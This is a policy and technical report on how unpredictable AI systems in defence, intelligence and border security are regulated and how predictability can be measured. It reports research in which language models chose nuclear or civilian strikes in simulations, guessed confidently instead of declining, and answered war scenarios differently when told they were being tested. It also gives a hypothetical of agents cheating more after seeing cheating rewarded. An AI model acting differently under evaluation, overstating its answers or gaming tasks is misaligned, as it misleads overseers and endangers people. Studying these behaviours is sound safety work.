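# Incentives to limit unpredictable AI in national security, and accountability for its errors

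## What the predictability problem is and which rules reach national security AI

The predictability problem is the difficulty of foreseeing what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do once an agency puts it to use. It can arise wherever people use machine learning, but in defence, intelligence and border security, unexpected behaviour can lead to someone being killed or detained, and secrecy often keeps those affected from learning that software was involved. Governments can reduce the problem by testing systems, withholding approval, writing terms into contracts or letting courts award damages. Each of these gives the developer (the organisation that builds the system, often a contractor) or the deployer (the agency or armed force that uses it) a reason to limit unpredictability. When a system still makes an error, someone has to investigate, someone has to answer for it, and the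 person harmed may want an explanation or compensation. How well these incentives and remedies work depends on what counts as unpredictable and which laws apply to national security.

### An outcome nobody could foresee

In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) used the term "predictability problem" for the risks that arise when an AI system may not be predictable, and examined what those risks mean for governing AI in national security. They wrote for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They defined predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do once deployed, regardless of whether the outcome is correct or follows logically from how the system works. A result can therefore follow from the code and the data and still be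 unexpected.

Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), concluded that unpredictability permanently rules out perfectly safe AI, although people can still predict some things about the systems they design. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, asked how predictable and understandable an AI weapon should be in any given use. Taddeo and colleagues later extended the question from weapons to all of national security, and reviewed British, European and American policy to see whether it addressed the problem.

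An invented case makes the definition easier to handle. A contractor's system makes 10,000 referrals of travellers a year to a border security agency. Of these, 1,000 are wrong, in that the traveller had done nothing to warrant one, and 400 of the wrong referrals lead to wrongful detention. So one referral in ten is wrong, and one in twenty-five puts a blameless person in detention. (The figures leave out everyone the system let through, so they give no idea of what it missed.)

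Whether this system is predictable depends on how closely its errors match what the contractor and the agency forecast before launch. If they had forecast about 1,000 wrong referrals, most of them people whose names resemble entries on a watch list, the system would be not very accurate but fairly predictable, and the agency could put a second check on those names. If they had forecast 200, or had the total right but the errors fell on a group nobody had thought about, such as nurses who commute between two countries, the agency would have had no chance to prepare, even though its annual report would show the same figures.

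Reliability also differs from predictability. Reliability concerns whether a system fails, and *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out that failures can be predictable. A surveillance drone whose camera fogs over whenever the temperature drops below minus twenty is unreliable in winter, but any crew can plan around the problem. The terms are easy to confuse, and the same glossary also describes predictability as the accuracy with which an AI carries out its task, which is a different property.

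Explainability mostly concerns what a system has already done. An analyst may work out why a sonar classifier mistook a pod of whales for a submarine, even if they had no way to predict the mistake beforehand. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists unpredictability and lack of explainability as separate difficulties, and links explainability to diagnosing failures and to whether commanders trust a recommendation. A good explanation of one failure may help predict the next one, but a long and well-kept record of a system's behavior can also support a good forecast, even if nobody can explain that behavior.

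A predictable system is not necessarily fair. The campaign group Statewatch worries in *Cop out* that AI will lend a "veneer of technical objectivity" to police and criminal justice systems that already discriminate, and that removing bias from the software will not change the wider pattern of exclusion. A border system that refers far too many people of one nationality every month, exactly as forecast, would be predictable but indefensible.

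*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that full predictability is in many situations unnecessary or impractical, and that people often use AI because its outputs are original. It also describes many things one might try to predict, from a system's response to one query to the direction of the whole field. Border officers do not need to foresee each of the system's referrals, but they do need to know roughly how often it will be wrong, about whom, and what happens to those people next.

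### Where the surprises come from

Taddeo and colleagues identify two sources of the problem, one of which is error that nobody finds in time. So many people and stages are involved in designing, developing and deploying a system that no one can account for every source of error or every behaviour that might emerge. Testing helps, but engineers cannot test every condition. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* adds that small changes to a modern model's input can produce chaotic changes in its output, and that there is usually no formal theory that guarantees its behaviour. Military procurement developed around mechanical systems, which typically fail in repeatable ways. The failures of AI systems can depend on context and are hard to anticipate, according to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025).

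Freezing an AI system, so that it stops learning once it is in service, only partly solves the problem. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) argues that frozen systems are intrinsically unpredictable too. If the training and testing data do not represent the problem well, the learned function may produce unforeseen values where the data were thin. Representative data are hardest to get where the environment is complex and the system interacts with many other agents. In recurrent models, the output also depends on an internal state shaped by earlier inputs, so the same input can give different results on different days. Most of these features are present at a border, where travellers change their routes and some try to deceive the system.

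Unpredictability also has another source. Taddeo and colleagues argue that even if designers made no mistakes, a deployed system may still produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted, and unforeseeable at the time of deployment. Suppose the border agency wants the system to refer people who travel as smugglers have, buying late one-way tickets to a remote province and carrying a lot of cash. Then an earthquake hits that province, and hundreds of relief workers buy one-way tickets the same evening and take cash because the banks there have closed. The system refers them, and every referral matches the pattern the agency asked for. An engineer would find no bug, because the error was in people's assumptions about the world in which the system would run.

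This second source gives the 2022 definition its force, but later writers have not always taken it into account. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies the predictability problem to large language models that advise on military decisions, and describes their outputs as inherently unpredictable. Much of its evidence, though, is that such models hallucinate, repeat misinformation and identify patterns that are not there. These are errors, and errors can be predictable. If a model invents facts in a known share of its answers to known kinds of question, a staff officer can allow for that. The paper also repeats a more useful point from Taddeo and colleagues, that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem even where unpredictability is inherent.

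### What the 2022 report proposed

The leading recommendation of the eight made by Taddeo and colleagues is that governments should centre regulation on the human-machine team, meaning the people and the AI system that together produce a decision, instead of on the AI system alone. The traveller case shows why this is sensible. Of the 1,000 wrong referrals, 600 did not end in detention, presumably because an officer checked the traveller and let them go. The number of wrongful detentions, 400, therefore depends on both the officers and the software. It may change a great deal if the officers are trained differently or must handle twice as many referrals an hour, even if the software stays the same.

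This calls for shared standards for assembling such teams and procedures for auditing them. Taddeo and colleagues want certification schemes to assess the predictability of the AI systems themselves, alongside the usual requirements of trustworthy AI. They also want the cost-benefit analyses and impact assessments that inform deployment decisions to cover the predictability problem, including its possible effects on human rights and democratic values. To manage the remaining risk, they suggest adapting ALARP, the rule from safety regulation that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", but they add that this framework would not be enough without further policy, guidance and training. Under all of these proposals, the more a decision matters, the greater the duty of care on those who design, develop and use the system, and the lower the risk they may accept.

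A standard or an audit changes what a contractor does only if somebody with authority can require it, and general AI laws mostly don't apply to national security.

### The European exemptions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems to the extent that a ministry, company or any other body places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, gives two reasons: national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties, and public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

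A good deal hangs on the word "exclusively", and the recital works through what happens when a system has other uses as well. Applied to the traveller system, the cases come out as follows:

- The contractor supplies the system only to a security service, for national security work. The Act does not apply.
- The security service later lends it to the police for ordinary smuggling cases, perhaps just for a summer. That use falls under the Act, and whoever uses the system for policing has to make sure that it complies.
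- The contractor sells it from the start for both national security and law enforcement. The Act applies and the contractor must comply, but the security service may still use the system for its own excluded purposes.
- The contractor sells it for civilian purposes and a security service takes it up, with or without changes. The service's use is outside the Act.

The last case shows that the exemption depends on how a system is used. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption more loosely, as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. A reader who relied on that wording would wrongly conclude that an off-the-shelf civilian product stays under the Act when an intelligence service runs it.

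It is harder to say whether border control counts as national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) explains how the EU's Court of Justice has tried to distinguish national security from public security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court tied national security to the essential functions of the state and to activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. Public security covers the more general and permanent risk of disturbance and serious crime. EU law defines the two using much the same interests, so the difference depends on how grave and immediate a threat is, which a contractor can't determine while building a product. On this reading, a system that refers 10,000 travellers a year, mainly for smuggling or false papers, looks like public security and belongs under the Act. An agency that described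 the same work as counter-terrorism could argue that it is exempt. Civil society groups fear this will happen at the border, and Vogiatzoglou thinks some member states may be eager to stretch the exemption that far.

She also doubts that the exemption is lawful. The court held in the same ruling that states can claim the national security exception only for purely governmental activity, with no private party involved, whereas Article 2(3) extends it to private companies. A future judgment might narrow the exemption. Until then, data protection law limits its effect, because that law still applies where a company, such as an internet provider, first collected the personal data. That seems to include a referral system that runs on airlines' booking records. Where data protection law applies, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would apply too, and the European Convention on Human Rights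 has no general exclusion for national security. These laws limit how data is handled and how rights are interfered with, but they do not directly require anyone to forecast what a system will do.

Vogiatzoglou gives a commercial reason why the gap may be smaller in practice. Security agencies often lack the money and skill to build such systems without industry, and a contractor that also wants to sell to the police would have to maintain two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Many may build only the compliant version. That seems plausible for a border product with several possible customers, but much less so for targeting software that has only one.

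Even where the Act does apply, its main duties are not yet in force. Annex III of the Act lists eight categories of high-risk use, including border control, which carry obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed those obligations by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the Act takes full effect in 2028. Vogiatzoglou adds that the requirements are fairly basic and have many exceptions for law enforcement.

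The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Article 9 obliges each state to ensure accountability for adverse impacts on human rights that result from AI, but Article 3 contains three exemptions. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it conducts them consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, as a live trial on passengers surely could. Article 3(4) excludes national defence unconditionally.

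*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, treats Article 3(2) as a blanket exemption and warns that unclear limits threaten legal certainty, especially because private firms do so much of the development. "Blanket" is a little strong for the national security clause, which leaves the state free to apply the treaty and restates duties it already has. The word would fit the defence clause better. Still, the national security clause adds no new duty, and the EU will not add one either. According to an EU text carried by EU Monitor, the AI Act is to be the Union's main instrument for implementing the treaty, and the Act has its own exemption.

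### Defence policy and surveillance law in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom relies on defence policy to govern AI in its armed forces and on surveillance law to govern it in its intelligence agencies. The defence side rests on *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a Joint Service Publication issued by the Ministry of Defence (MoD). The ministry defines AI broadly as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. It prefers this working description to the clearer legal definition in the National Security and Investment Act, which it finds less helpful in practice. The broad definition has the advantage that few contractors could argue their product is not AI. The weakness of relying on policy is that the ministry can rewrite it without going to Parliament, and a breach is not in itself against the law.

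The main statute for the intelligence agencies is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which sets the conditions on which they may intercept communications or hold large sets of personal data, and requires such intrusions to be necessary and proportionate. The Act concerns how an agency gets and keeps data, and has no separate test of whether the agency can foresee what a model will do with that data. However, an agency that cannot foresee this may have some trouble showing that the intrusion is proportionate. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined the policy questions AI raises in this area two years before the Turing report.

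Neither regime would cover the invented border agency well. The defence rulebook would not bind it because it is not part of the armed forces, and most of the surveillance statute would not apply if its referrals draw on ordinary booking and passport records instead of intercepted material. It would then be governed mainly by general data protection law and public law, neither of which is specifically about the predictability of AI.

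### NSPM-11 in the United States

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25, the memorandum the Biden administration issued in October 2024. The summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists AI safety and security among the older memorandum's priorities, along with governance frameworks for responsible use (*National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the replacement as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

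The text partly supports this. The President complains in it of "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, and the first two of the policy's four pillars concern getting more AI sooner. "Adoption" means finding missions where AI would help and removing barriers to rapid deployment. "Adaptation" means taking commercial or open-source systems from a range of suppliers, and building in-house where those will not do. The third pillar, "assurance", bears most on predictability. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to go through testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It also calls for contract rules to stop suppliers from disabling or altering a system that the forces depend on. The fourth, "accountability", forbids the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and leaves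 commanders and heads of agencies responsible for compliance. Testing is therefore still required, but so is making the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", and an official with an unfinished evaluation will be under pressure to do both.

The White House defines the four qualities it asks for, but it does not define predictability. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in various circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

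The omission matters because a system can have all four qualities and still be unpredictable. The qualities do help, since a steerable system should produce fewer surprises than one that nobody can steer. But the traveller system could have all four. Suppose nine in ten of its referrals must be right, and it meets that requirement year after year, even at a new airport with different passengers. The agency can redirect it from smuggling to forged documents, monitor its results and switch it off. Still, nobody has had to state in advance which travellers it will wrongly refer, or how many of them will be detained. Controllability in particular comes into play once something has happened, when the 400 people are already in detention.

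The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" has the same gap. It covers degraded performance and data loss or spillage, including technical malfunctions and attacks by adversaries. The relief workers' referrals involve none of these. The system performed as well on the night of the earthquake as on any other, so an agency that strictly followed the definition would have no incident to respond to.

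Much depends on the documents that the memorandum orders. Within 90 days, by early September 2026, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) was to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and officials were to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Within 120 days, by early October, the defence and intelligence chiefs were to submit standard methods for testing and evaluation, for White House review before any publication. The memorandum allows those methods to include a comparison between what a developer forecast and what the system then did, but doesn't require it. The public may never see the methods, because officials can classify them as they think appropriate. The memorandum also ends, as such documents usually do, with a clause saying that it creates no right enforceable against the United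 States or its officers, so a traveller could not sue on the basis of the memorandum even if an agency had ignored it completely.

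## How predictability can be measured

In a predictability assessment, an agency writes down what it expects a system to do, runs the system, and compares the results with the forecast. The testing methods that NSPM-11 ordered may include such an assessment. The basic arithmetic is simple enough for a spreadsheet, but deciding what to forecast is harder, as is finding test cases that resemble the ones the system will meet in service.

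### What to forecast, and who should do it

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* formally separates the system's task, such as deciding whether to refer a traveller, from the task of forecasting how well that will turn out. A forecaster at the border agency only has to estimate the chance that a given referral will be right, without reproducing the contractor's software or guessing its next output. The paper calls the quantity to be forecast a "validity indicator", which can be any measurable outcome, including correctness, safety, fairness or response time.

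Whether a forecast of a system's performance proves accurate can depend on which indicator the agency picks. If a referral counts as valid whenever it matches the smuggling pattern, then all the referrals of relief workers who bought one-way tickets after the earthquake were valid, and a forecast of near-perfect performance that night would have been correct. The same forecast would have been badly wrong if a referral counts as valid only when the traveller had done something to warrant it. Only this stricter indicator captures outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted, and a contractor free to choose will probably prefer the looser one.

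The forecast can draw on facts about the case, the system and the user: here, the traveller's booking and papers, the version of the software, and the officer on shift. It can also use information that the system itself never sees, such as whether stronger systems fail on similar cases. In its simplest form, the definition of unpredictability is:

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i, s and u stand for the case, the system and the user. V is the validity indicator, v is its actual value, and p̂ is a forecaster's estimate of the probabilities. S is a rule that scores the estimate against the result, with lower scores for better forecasts, and E is the average over all cases. The minimum is taken over all the forecasters that somebody could build within a given budget. Unpredictability is therefore the average score of the best of these forecasters.

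Under this definition, a system's predictability depends on who is forecasting. A contractor with years of test logs may be able to predict errors that look random to the agency that bought the product. Some forecasting error will also remain no matter how much anyone spends. If a system succeeds at random seven times in ten, the best possible forecast is a 70% chance of success, which will still be off every time because each attempt either succeeds or fails.

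Average performance is a poor substitute for a measure of predictability. In an illustration with six self-driving cars, all six have the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger with a map and a weather report can tell when to stay at home. Two others fail in no pattern that a simple forecaster could find.

People can make these forecasts, but not very well. How hard a question looks to people is a good guide to whether a language model will answer it correctly, yet people make little use of this when deciding which answers to reject. Many AI systems can also report their own confidence, which is convenient, but the agency has to run the system to get the figure. Later training can also make the figure less accurate, and fine-tuning on human preferences has done so markedly in some language models.

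The remaining option is a separate model, called an assessor, that only predicts whether the main system's output will be valid. Engineers run the main system on a large set of test cases, record which outputs were valid, and train the assessor to predict validity from the features of each case. For a new case, the assessor estimates the probability that the output will be valid. If that probability is too low, the agency can send the case to a person without running the main system.

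In one experiment, four versions of GPT-3, an early language model, put messy data into a standard format. Before each run, a small model called an assessor estimated the chance that the answer would be right. The researchers rejected only the cases to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55.2% on all cases to 69.2% on those that remained, without any change to GPT-3. The GPT-3 models' own confidence predicted success slightly better than the assessor did, but measuring it required running GPT-3 in full on every case.

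Training or scoring an assessor requires a record of which outputs were right. A border agency can get one for the travellers it refers for investigation, since the investigation usually shows whether the referral was right. An intelligence service that asks a model to judge a foreign minister's intentions may never learn whether the judgment was right, and would then have no such record.

### Calibration and the Brier score

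A forecaster is calibrated if the events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they give. Calibration alone is not very useful. If a system is right in 90% of cases, as the traveller system is, a forecaster who gives every case a 90% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the agency tell which referrals to distrust.

The Brier score does distinguish this forecaster from a more useful one. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and result:

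Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave that the system would be right in a case, and o is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

A forecaster who always says 0.90 is off by 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and by 0.9 in the tenth. The score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

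A second forecaster studies the cases more closely. She gives a probability of 0.99 for 80% of them and 0.54 for the rest, and she is calibrated too. The first group contributes 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 on average, and the second 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484. Weighted by their shares of the cases, these add up to 0.0576.

The system is as accurate as before, since 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 is still 0.90, but the agency can now target its checks better. Of its 10,000 referrals a year, 8,000 are in the sure group, which contains about 80 errors. The other 2,000 contain 920 of the 1,000 wrong referrals. If officers gave a second check to 2,000 referrals picked at random, they would expect 200 of them to be wrong. If they check the 2,000 outside the sure group instead, they cover 920 errors with the same effort.

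Exaggerating confidence also worsens the expected score. If a contractor knows that the doubtful referrals are right only 54% of the time but claims 90%, the expected score on those cases rises from about 0.25 to 0.38. Honest forecasts score best on average, so an agency might consider tying payment to the score.

Scores from different systems are not directly comparable. If a system is right 99% of the time, a forecaster who knows only that average will score 0.0099, far better than the careful forecaster above. A fairer measure is how much a forecaster improves on the score of someone who knows only the system's average. The careful forecaster's score of 0.0576 is a 36% improvement on the 0.09 that such a person would get for the system she forecasts.

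Real data show similar gains. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports results from a contest in which software agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. Forecasting from the overall success rate gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate lowered it to 0.176. A model given the agent's identity and three facts about the task (the size of the reward, its distance and its position on one axis) lowered it further, to 0.154.

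A system that always fails is perfectly predictable and scores 0, so readers should consider the score together with the system's accuracy. In the same contest, the agent Sparklemotion was more accurate than the agent Juohmaru but much harder to predict. An agency might reasonably prefer Juohmaru if it can give someone else the tasks that Juohmaru will predictably fail.

### Forecasting from the demands of a task

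The GPT-3 assessor covered one narrow task, but a defence ministry may use the same language model for translation, logistics and many other purposes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to forecast success across many tasks by measuring what each question demands. They wrote 18 scoring guides for demands such as logical reasoning, specialist knowledge and understanding what other people believe. A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on scales from 0 to "5 or above". After 15 language models had answered the questions, the researchers trained a small assessor for each model to predict its success on a question from the demand ratings and from how easy its answer was to guess.

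They measured how well the assessors told successes from failures using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they built one forecaster from a numerical summary of each question's words and another by retraining a language model to read the whole question.

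| Questions the forecaster had to deal with | Demand ratings | Word summary | Retrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From tasks it had not seen | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From whole benchmarks it had not seen | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings did about as well as the retrained language model on familiar questions, and better on unfamiliar ones. They also took much less computing, with four seconds of training on a laptop processor for each model, compared with 300 hours on a specialised chip. Their forecasts stayed well calibrated, with an average gap between forecast and observed frequency of 0.01 on familiar questions and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

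The bottom row is the most relevant to national security, where people worry most about new situations. In that row, the forecaster that relied on word summaries did slightly worse than chance. The demand-based figure dropped only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, which works through a chain of reasoning before it answers. Nearly all of today's leading models reason this way, so the average may overstate how well the method works for them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop in performance mainly to a lack of varied and very hard questions in their set, which more data could fix. The newest of their 15 models are now almost two years old, so somebody needs to repeat the test before an agency relies on these numbers.

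Another limit of the method, which more data will not remove, is that every question had an answer a grader could mark as right or wrong. There is no such answer to whether a government should respond to a border incident with a threat, so the forecast has to be about how the model will behave rather than whether it is correct.

### How steady language models are in military decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of behaviour in eight language models. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country was making the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, choosing from a fixed list of options that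 the researchers shuffled on every run, which produced about 380,000 responses in total.

In the scenarios about escalating a crisis, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option (a threat or an actual strike) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. All five runs agreed more often on prompts about arms control (65%) and about whether a country should seek nuclear weapons (99%), where the models nearly always answered no.

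Other differences in the results can be large without making the models much harder to predict. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. That gap may be alarming, but a forecaster who knows which country the model is advising can allow for it. Disagreement between repeated runs of the same question is harder to allow for, because by design the runs differ only in the order of the options. If a model picks a nuclear option in two runs out of five, the best forecast is 40% for every run, which gives a Brier score of 0.24.

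The setting that controls randomness in the models' output was at 1, which allows considerable variation between runs. If an agency lowered it, repeated runs would probably agree more often, but a staff officer who worded the question slightly differently might still get a different answer. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had already found that five models gave free-form recommendations that differed in substance as well as in wording. The advice varied less when the question concerned a specific incident than when it covered the crisis as a whole, perhaps because there were fewer sensible things to recommend. If that explanation is right, an agency can make the advice somewhat more predictable by asking narrower questions.

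A model can be consistent and still behave badly. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether five generals, or one general asked five times, would have agreed more often than the models did. The test also used multiple-choice questions, which is presumably not how anyone would consult a model about nuclear war. The results are stronger evidence that an evaluator can learn very little from a single run than evidence of how a model would act in a real command post.

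A longer simulation can also reveal behaviour that a single question would miss. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall ran three models through 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The average casualty value of the strikes the models chose, on Drinkall's scale of simulated civilian harm, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a forecast based on the early turns would have underestimated the later harm.

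### Guessing instead of declining to answer

An analyst who uses a language model to look up facts wants it to decline when it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of this from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test penalises wrong answers. Most benchmarks give credit for a lucky guess and none for declining, which encourages overconfidence in training. The test also measures what the firm calls a hallucination rate: of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining.

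Some leading models guess more often than they decline. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra still ranked second among all models in the share of questions it answered correctly, so knowing the answers and knowing when to decline are separate abilities.

These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out the questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose that two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first answers 236 of the remaining 400 wrongly and declines 164. At 4%, the second answers 16 wrongly and declines 384. By declining, the second model in effect flags most of its own failures, much as the careful forecaster did with the doubtful referrals. The first gives its user 836 answers, more than a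 quarter of them wrong, and doesn't indicate which ones.

### Where forecasts break down

All of these methods learn from past cases, so they become less reliable when conditions change. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, found that the models made substantially worse decisions in urban fighting than in open or desert terrain, and were most accurate in conventional wars between states. The largest commercial models stayed above 0.65 on its quality scale even in complex scenarios. Small models, of the kind that can run on equipment in the field, consistently fell below 0.25 in all but the simplest scenarios. An agency that had tested a small model only in simple desert scenarios could not use the results to predict how it would perform in complex urban ones.

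Adversaries change the conditions on purpose. If smugglers learn that officers expect to find mistakes among people who look like commuting nurses, some of them will start to look like commuting nurses. The 54% forecast for that group would then be out of date, and its error would help the people the agency wants to catch. The agency therefore wants a system that is predictable to itself but not to those it watches, which gives it a legitimate reason to keep its forecasts secret. It can at least check whether simple tricks change the system's decisions. One of Artificial Analysis's indexes now tests whether a model's decision holds when someone reorders or rewords the options, or negates the question. But passing shows only that the model withstands accidental changes of this sort, and a determined opponent will look for other kinds.

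An update to a model can make forecasts of its performance obsolete. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, Artificial Analysis found that it scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on a general index but 14 points lower on one of the tests for coding agents, where it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. Users who had learned how far to trust the old version on such questions would have had to learn again, even though the new one was better overall. Suppliers can also change a model that customers use over the internet without telling them. Even if the model stays the same, the instructions, documents and tools that an agency adds may change what it does, so tests should cover the system as configured. Because the demand ratings describe the questions and not the model, they can be reused after an update. The agency only has to run the new version on the old questions and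 retrain an inexpensive assessor.

Rare failures are hard to measure because it takes many test runs to observe them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models made decisions for simulated countries. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose a violent or nuclear action. If a system does something disastrous once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it nine times out of ten. An evaluator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

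The Brier score is little help in measuring the risk of rare, severe errors. A forecaster who says that a rare disaster will never happen can score only one part in a hundred million worse than one who knows the true odds. The score also gives errors the same weight whatever their severity, so a needless question at a check-in desk counts as much as a missile fired at a hospital. An agency that cares about the difference has to forecast severe outcomes separately. For very rare ones, it may have to reason from how the system works, because there will be no cases to count until the harm has happened.

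Running a test more times does not help if the model behaves differently when tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 language models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. He used 32 versions of the scenario and repeated each ten times. He then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the top. Average willingness fell from 20.72 to 7.29, and it fell for all 20 models. The score for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.83 to 0.06.

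The sentence also changed which factor most affected the answers. The chance of winning had the largest effect in 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12 with it. An assessor trained on answers from the announced test would therefore have mispredicted both the level and the pattern of answers in the unannounced one. Chupilkin says that this is not evidence of deception. Few evaluators would tell a model so plainly that it is being tested, but a model may pick up subtler signs. He recommends that auditors compare open tests with less obvious ones, and it seems an agency should do at least that before it trusts a reassuring result.

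Testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) one at a time can also mislead an agency that intends to use many of them together. Suppose that an agent cheats on 2% of its tasks when it works alone, but on 40% once it has seen a teammate get credit for cheating. An evaluator who tested agents individually would forecast 2%, but the actual rate would be twenty times higher in any part of a network where agents had seen cheating rewarded. The full version of the formal definition can account for this because it covers whole populations of systems and users, and their history. However, gathering the data requires more resources, because each test case is an entire network instead of a single agent.

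The forecast should also include how the human operator will respond, which is probably the part agencies are most likely to leave out. In the traveller case, four in ten wrong referrals used to end in detention. If that rate held across both groups, about 32 of the 80 blameless people in the sure group and 368 of the 920 in the doubtful group were detained each year. If the agency then tells its officers which group each referral is in, they will look harder at the doubtful ones, and many of the 368 will go home. But the officers may also accept the sure ones without question, in which case all 80 could be detained. Total wrongful detentions would still be likely to fall sharply, but an innocent traveller in the sure group would be more likely to be detained than before.

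The officers' behaviour also affects the record from which the assessor learns. If nobody questions the sure referrals, officers will find fewer of the mistakes among them, and the assessor will look better every year. The agency can guard against this by fully checking a random sample of the sure group and by scoring forecasts of detentions as well as referrals. The checks mean paying officers to re-examine hundreds of cases in which the software is almost always right.

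## Why developers and agencies invest too little in predictability

Tests and checks cost money, and they often benefit other people more than the developer or the deployer. When the traveller system makes a mistake, an innocent person may miss a flight or spend a night in a cell, while the contractor keeps its fee and the agency moves on to the next referral. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect people to spend too little on preventing it. Legal scholars have long studied this problem in ordinary accidents, and their work helps show when the threat of damages would make a contractor test its system.

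### Who pays for an accident and who can prevent it

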